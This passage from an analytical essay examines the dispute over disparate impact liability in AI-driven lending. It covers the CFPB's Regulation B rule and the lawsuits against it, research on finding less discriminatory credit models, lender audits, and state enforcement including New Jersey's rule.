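The Trump administration had made a similar argument about correcting for bias in language models. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He argued in the order that developers had sacrificed accuracy to diversity, equity and inclusion, and gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. He told federal agencies to buy only language models that put factual accuracy first and do not favour an ideology. The order applies to government purchases and does not regulate private lenders' scoring models.

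The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) published Rice's response on 25 July, in her name but worded on behalf of the organisation. She praised parts of the Action Plan, including its support for consumer protection, worker training, American competitiveness and new energy sources for AI. She also asked the government to make sure that data centres did not pollute or take power and water from underserved communities. NFHA added the subject to its AI principles a year later.

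Rice opposed the "woke AI" order. She argued that training data often reflects discrimination, so developers have to test language models for bias and train them not to repeat it. Principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, she said, help them do so. In her view, this work serves the administration's own stated goal of accurate output.

Rice and Trump were partly talking about different things. An agency can check whether a model gives worse answers about Black tenants without wanting it to draw the founding fathers as Black. But Rice also said that anti-discrimination laws "require this standard", which seems too broad. The Fair Housing Act and ECOA apply when someone uses a model in a housing or credit decision, and don't set general rules for training chatbots.

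### Uncertainty and new kinds of credit

Some lenders support the CFPB for a more practical reason. The CFPB argues that the threat of liability may stop a lender from trying a new product, because the lender cannot be sure how it will affect every protected group. It adds that disparate impact liability may increase the burden on AI developers and make it harder to use AI to widen access to credit. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* welcomes the rule as a way to reduce uncertainty and "avoid chilling innovative, inclusive credit programs". Another industry group told the CFPB that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently, leaving credit unions with shifting findings.

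NFHA and its co-signatories agree that uncertainty is a problem but blame it on a lack of guidance. They say lenders hesitate to test their models when regulators have not explained what they expect, and that withdrawing guidance made this worse. Their evidence that AI leaders share this view is fairly weak. It includes an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for government oversight, but he was talking about very powerful models, not the kind used to assess mortgage applications. The complaint about guidance is better supported, because lenders and fairness software companies had told Congress much the same thing in 2021.

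Several supporters of the CFPB's rule asked it to confirm that lenders may still use proxy analysis, which estimates applicants' race or other characteristics from other data so that the lender can check for gaps between groups. Lenders need a method like this to do the testing Rice wants, because they usually cannot ask non-mortgage applicants their race. The CFPB declined, saying that the advice would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to explain other laws. It also left courts to decide whether statistics alone can support a claim of disparate treatment.

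The rule may change banks' practices less than either side suggests. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would keep much the same fair lending programmes because state enforcers and private claimants could still sue them over disparate impact. If so, lenders will not save much money, and some of the protection Rice fears losing will remain, at least where other laws apply.

Rice predicts that the rule will lead to "less credit access for many people" and make markets less sound, while supporters expect more products and more flexible lending. One anonymous supporter told the CFPB that no clear evidence showed disparate impact liability had improved access to credit for protected groups. The agency based its decision mainly on the statute's wording, so it did not need to show which forecast was right.

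### The lawsuits over Regulation B

NFHA sued the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, on 27 May 2026 in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Rise Economy, a non-profit, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the case. Relman Colfax (2026), the law firm that represents them alongside two non-profit legal groups, calls the companies "fair lending compliance firms". Both work in fairness testing, so they stand to lose business if lenders stop looking for disparate impact. This commercial interest does not make their legal arguments wrong.

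The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside federal agency rules made unlawfully or without good reasons. They say the CFPB misread ECOA, exceeded its authority, failed to justify the change and skipped required steps. Byrd-Chichester criticised the thirty-day comment period over Thanksgiving and the lack of a review panel for small businesses. The plaintiffs also argue that the rule is "independently invalid" because Vought's appointment was unlawful, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

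The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Fair Housing Alliance reported that its AI team used four language models to sort the comments and found that 96 per cent of the unique ones opposed removing disparate impact. The CFPB acknowledges that most comments opposed the proposal, but an agency can adopt an unpopular rule if it considers the important objections and explains its answers. The CFPB responded at length to objections about the statute's wording and much more briefly to those about AI. It also argues that the number and detail of the comments show that people had enough time to comment.

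In her statement on the suit, Rice said organisations had to "step into the breach when federal institutions abandon their mission". The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued, so it took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides have since agreed to file cross-motions for summary judgment, in which each will ask Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial. If she decides the case on the comment period or on Vought's appointment, NFHA could get the old regulation back without a ruling on whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

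A second challenge began on 29 October 2026, when the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, says they are contesting all three changes to Regulation B. Massachusetts falls under a different appeals court, which is not bound by the District of Columbia court's earlier remark about ECOA's wording. The two cases could therefore produce conflicting answers, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to take up the question it has left open.

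## Evidence on fairer models and on enforcement without federal agencies

Rice's proposals rest on two disputed practical claims that the lawsuits over Regulation B will not settle. The first is that companies can often find a fairer model without giving up much accuracy, and the second is that individuals and civil rights groups cannot police these systems well by themselves. Researchers have produced a good deal of evidence on the first claim since 2024. There is less evidence on the second, and much of it comes from parties to the dispute.

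### How a lender searches for a fairer model

A lender looking for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) starts with the model it already uses or plans to use. Its developers train many alternatives by changing the variables, the settings or only the random choices made during training. They test each one on past borrowers who were not in the training data, measuring how well it predicts default and how its approval rates differ between groups. Then they discard the models that predict too poorly and pick the remaining one with the smallest difference in approval rates.

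The search can work because different models are often about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that one of two equally accurate models may select members of a group much less often than the other. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) calculates how likely a person's result is to flip between such models. These flips are awkward for a lender because they mean some refusals depend on little more than which good model the developers happened to keep.

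The figures below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 60% | 58% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 47% |
| Black approval rate divided by White rate | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Correct forecasts | 85.0% | 84.6% |

With 1,000 applicants from each group, model B would approve 50 more Black applicants and 20 fewer White ones. Its ratio also passes 0.80, a rule of thumb from employment law that does not decide lending cases. But the table doesn't show whether the lender has to switch. The lost accuracy might cost very little on small loans and a lot on large ones, and somebody still has to decide how much cost a lender must bear under the law.

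Regulators have not been consistent about how much added cost companies must accept for a less discriminatory alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two statements by HUD. In its 2020 rule, which a court blocked, HUD said companies need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

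### What the studies found

NFHA's *Research* page describes a preliminary 2024 project with FairPlay. Their method reduced disparities for groups such as Black and Hispanic borrowers by up to 13 per cent in mortgage underwriting and up to 20 per cent in pricing, with no loss of accuracy. These figures are the best results, and FairPlay sells this kind of work. NFHA and FairPlay also called for better data in the study.

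In 2025 NFHA's researchers tried a simpler search, comparing five standard types of model on 2021 mortgage records. Those records show whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. A model can therefore score well by copying lenders' past decisions, so its score is a poor measure of accuracy if those decisions were biased.

An independent study, *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024), used consumer finance data to test a method for detecting fairer models and found that ordinary models may discriminate unnecessarily. The method could help claimants as well as lenders.

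Critics of mandatory searches object that a company could always train one more model. Hays and colleagues propose that the company stop when the expected improvement from another model is no greater than *c*/*b*. The company sets both *c*, the cost of training another model, and *b*, the value it puts on reducing the gap by one unit. If another model costs $200 and the company values each percentage point at $10,000, it stops when it expects another model to reduce the gap by 0.02 points or less. The company cannot know the expected improvement exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability.

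On public credit and housing datasets, the gains fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases were tiny after fewer than ten. This largely resolves the worry about endless searching, at least for a company that keeps retraining the same way. It does not show that the company chose good variables. A company that places little value on fairness can also stop early and still follow the rule.

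### What lenders do in practice

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test their models. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending, and most lenders had formal procedures for testing models. To find fairer models, a few lenders trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. Most relied on removing one variable at a time and retraining the model, which several participants considered useless for complex models.

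Lenders also disagreed about how much loss of performance was acceptable. Some refused to accept any. One vendor described modellers rejecting an alternative because it scored 0.49, against the original's 0.50, on a measure of how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. Yet lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent as conditions change before they retrain it. Participants reasonably asked why a loss too small to matter for safety should rule out a less discriminatory model.

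This supports Rice's request for guidance, and some participants said they would welcome an official number. But several experts told National Mortgage News that lenders would try to game prescribed metrics (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*). Black and colleagues found that vague rules had given some lenders room to try better methods, while others had used them to do the minimum.

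The lender Upstart is an unusually public example of the disagreement. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. The firm found approval gaps for Black applicants and looked for models that would narrow them. The monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy an alternative model could acceptably lose. Relman Colfax has since represented NFHA in its suit against the CFPB, so neither side of the disagreement over accuracy is neutral.

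Upstart continued to search for alternatives. Its paper *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the method as improving fairness while keeping risk assessment accurate. A second model predicts an applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. This is Upstart's account of its own method, so it is not independent evidence of how well the method works.

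### When approval rates mislead

An audit of one online lender complicates Rice's account of biased data. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 personal loans made in 2019, with access to every variable in the lender's model. They compared how profitable the loans were across groups of borrowers. If a lender prices risk correctly, each group's loans should be about equally profitable, and unusually high profits from one group suggest that the lender is charging that group too much.

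Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent, against 8.3 per cent for men. The researchers could not see the lender's risk scores, so they built a similar model from the same variables. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. Black borrowers therefore got relatively favourable prices, while women paid too much.

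Adding race and sex to the model corrected these errors but barely changed its overall accuracy, so a single accuracy score can hide errors about particular groups. The change would also have lowered approvals for Black applicants by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Using such a model would be illegal. A lender that looked only at approval ratios could conclude that its model was too harsh on Black applicants even though its pricing errors favored them.

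The audit covers one lender and only people who received loans, so it cannot show whether the lender wrongly rejected anyone. It also does not refute Rice's account of past discrimination. The researchers suggest that Black borrowers with similar finances on paper may have less help from family and friends in a crisis, which could reflect that discrimination. But the audit does show that a history of bias does not necessarily make a model overestimate a disadvantaged group's risk. Rice's case for testing still holds, since the researchers found through testing that women were overpaying. Her case for replacing models is harder to apply when closing an approval gap would make a pricing error larger.

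### Whether testing is race-conscious

HUD spokesman Robbie Myers told POLITICO in April 2026 that disparate impact forces companies to "consider race on the front end". The story, *More landlords and lenders are using AI*, reports this, rather than anything about AI, as HUD's main objection. Whether the objection applies depends on what the lender does with the racial data.

Lenders usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, and many keep the estimates from the people building the model. One participant told Black and colleagues that modellers at their company would learn only that a model had failed and must change, without seeing the results that explained why. Another lender gave modellers an automatic bias check but limited how often they could run it, in case they inferred the racial data from repeated runs.

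Measuring a gap does not change anyone's application, so it is hard to call it race-conscious decision-making. Justice Scalia's objection applies more to choosing model B because it approves more Black applicants. Some lenders were comfortable using racial data only to choose between finished models, and many avoided newer methods that use it during training. Black and colleagues think the industry is more cautious than the law requires. A court could accept HUD's argument and still object to choosing between finished models, which an LDA search requires.

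### The $765 million estimate

In 2024 Rice cited an estimate that discriminatory mortgage pricing costs Black and Latino borrowers $765 million a year in extra interest. The figure came from a 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace. Rice should have used the lower estimate, just over $450 million, from the version they published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2022.

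The study looked at mortgages for which Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or federal insurance covered most of the default risk, so lenders had little reason to charge equally risky borrowers different rates. That makes the study good evidence of unfair pricing, but neither figure measures harm caused by AI, because both include loans priced by human loan officers. In the published study, racial gaps at online lenders were similar to those at other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller on federally insured loans.

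### Can private groups fill the gap?

Rice told POLITICO that it is "very hard" for a typical consumer to bring a complaint about an AI system because the work is slow and can be extremely expensive. She said regulators can "dig into the system" and make a company correct it. Private cases sometimes succeed. *More landlords and lenders are using AI* also describes a payout of more than $2 million, approved by a federal court in 2024, to renters who said a screening algorithm disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The renters argued that the algorithm relied heavily on credit scores and ignored the housing vouchers that helped them pay.

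The interviews by Black and colleagues support Rice's view that regulators are important. Participants said bank examinations, much more than private lawsuits, determined what testing lenders did. A lawyer at one lender said its searches for alternatives were "really probably more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than to avoid litigation. This weakens the prediction that banks would keep much the same programmes after the CFPB's rule. The interviews did not include smaller lenders, and they took place before the rule changed, so they cannot show what banks have done since.

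The National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint counts are much less informative. The 2025 total of 20,805 was about 13 per cent lower than the 24,001 for 2024, but the alliance warns that this does not mean discrimination fell. Funding disputes forced some groups to close temporarily and most to cut services, so they could take fewer complaints. The totals leave out complaints handled by HUD and by the state and local agencies it helps to fund. More than 55 per cent of the complaints concerned disability, and the totals do not show how many involved an algorithm.

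The groups' finances are precarious. HUD had typically awarded more than 100 grants a year, each worth between $75,000 and $425,000, to fight housing discrimination. In July 2026 it announced that it would instead spend $46 million of the $56 million available on five grants, including $25 million for a law school. NFHA and other groups sued. On 26 August Judge Myong Joun blocked the plan because HUD had not properly explained it (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*). HUD had said the changes would modernise the funding and broaden participation.

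NFHA announced the ruling under the title *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026). The groups may stay open for now, but an agency that loses because it explained its decision poorly can generally try again with better reasons. Even the largest grant would not pay for many specialists to examine a national lender's models, and the groups need the same money to handle ordinary complaints from tenants.

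Courts can preserve some earlier enforcement. Martinez (2026) reports in *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal* that the federal government failed in August 2026 to end a redlining settlement with Lakeland Bank early. Opponents had pointed out that the bank's new owner still owed millions of dollars to a mortgage subsidy fund. Preserving an existing settlement is easier than building a new case about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

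### What states can do

States have more power than private groups. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections still apply in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, and that they will enforce them. NFHA called the attorneys general "courageous" in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). But much of the country lies outside these fourteen states, and issuing guidance does not add investigators.

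States also cannot replace federal examiners at the largest banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state may sue a national bank under its own fair lending law but may not inspect the bank's records as a supervisor would. A state can therefore obtain a national bank's model through a lawsuit, but it cannot routinely check it beforehand. Many other lenders, and landlords, lack this protection.

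New Jersey has gone furthest towards what Rice wants. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate impact rule that covers housing and home lending, among other things. According to Law360, one of the state's examples is that automatically rejecting renters with low credit scores could be unlawful if checking for a steady job or income would be less discriminatory. State officials also say the rule's provisions on automated decisions apply to lending.

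The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group with more than 2,000 members, sued on 3 September 2026. It objects mainly that, in housing and lending, the test requires the company to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. HUD's 2013 regulation instead requires the claimant to prove that one does. New Jersey's approach gives companies a strong reason to search for alternatives, much as Rice's proposed federal duty would, and puts the burden of proof on the side that has the model and the data. Proving that something does not exist is difficult, but a search with a stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose might help a lender do it.

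The association also says a claimant can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the safest response is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the association for free, says "any statistical gap can trigger liability". That goes too far if it means a gap alone is enough to lose a case, since the rule lets a company justify its practice. The complaint about census figures is stronger, because a lender's applicants may differ considerably from the local population.

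New Jersey says the rule adds no liability and only clarifies how its agency and courts analyse claims, according to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*. Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that the association's lawyers call the rule "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". No judge had ruled when coverage of the case began in early September.

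### One national standard or many

Lenders have a reasonable argument for a single set of rules. They often use one model across the country, and testing it under several state standards costs money and may not help applicants. One state might judge a model by approval rates and another by pricing errors, and the audit by Coots and colleagues shows that these measures can conflict. Small lenders would struggle most. Romero reports that members of the Mortgage Bankers Association may need a separate rulebook for New Jersey.

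Lenders also want rules that last. David Dworkin, head of the National Housing Conference, an affordable housing coalition, told POLITICO he worries that lenders will adopt useful tools without guidance and face penalties "when the pendulum swings again". A federal statute would be harder to reverse than the guidance and executive orders of recent years.

Rice wants a federal statute too, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it should set a minimum or a maximum. The older civil rights laws set a minimum. ECOA displaces a state credit discrimination law only where the two are inconsistent, and the CFPB cannot find an inconsistency if the state law gives applicants more protection. The Fair Housing Act overrides state laws that require or permit housing discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association therefore needs to show that New Jersey's rule conflicts with federal law, not just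 that it is stricter. The association bases its claim of a conflict on its argument about race-conscious choices.

The Trump administration wants federal law or policy to displace more state AI law, which is known as preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation for a national framework. He criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. By August 2026, civil rights advocates were warning that new federal policies could hinder state regulation of discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

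Unless Congress passes a statute that overrides a state law, the task force still has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Preemption would damage Rice's agenda most if Congress removed state rules without creating a federal duty to test models. Lenders would then nominally have one national standard, but rejected applicants could have fewer ways to challenge a model.
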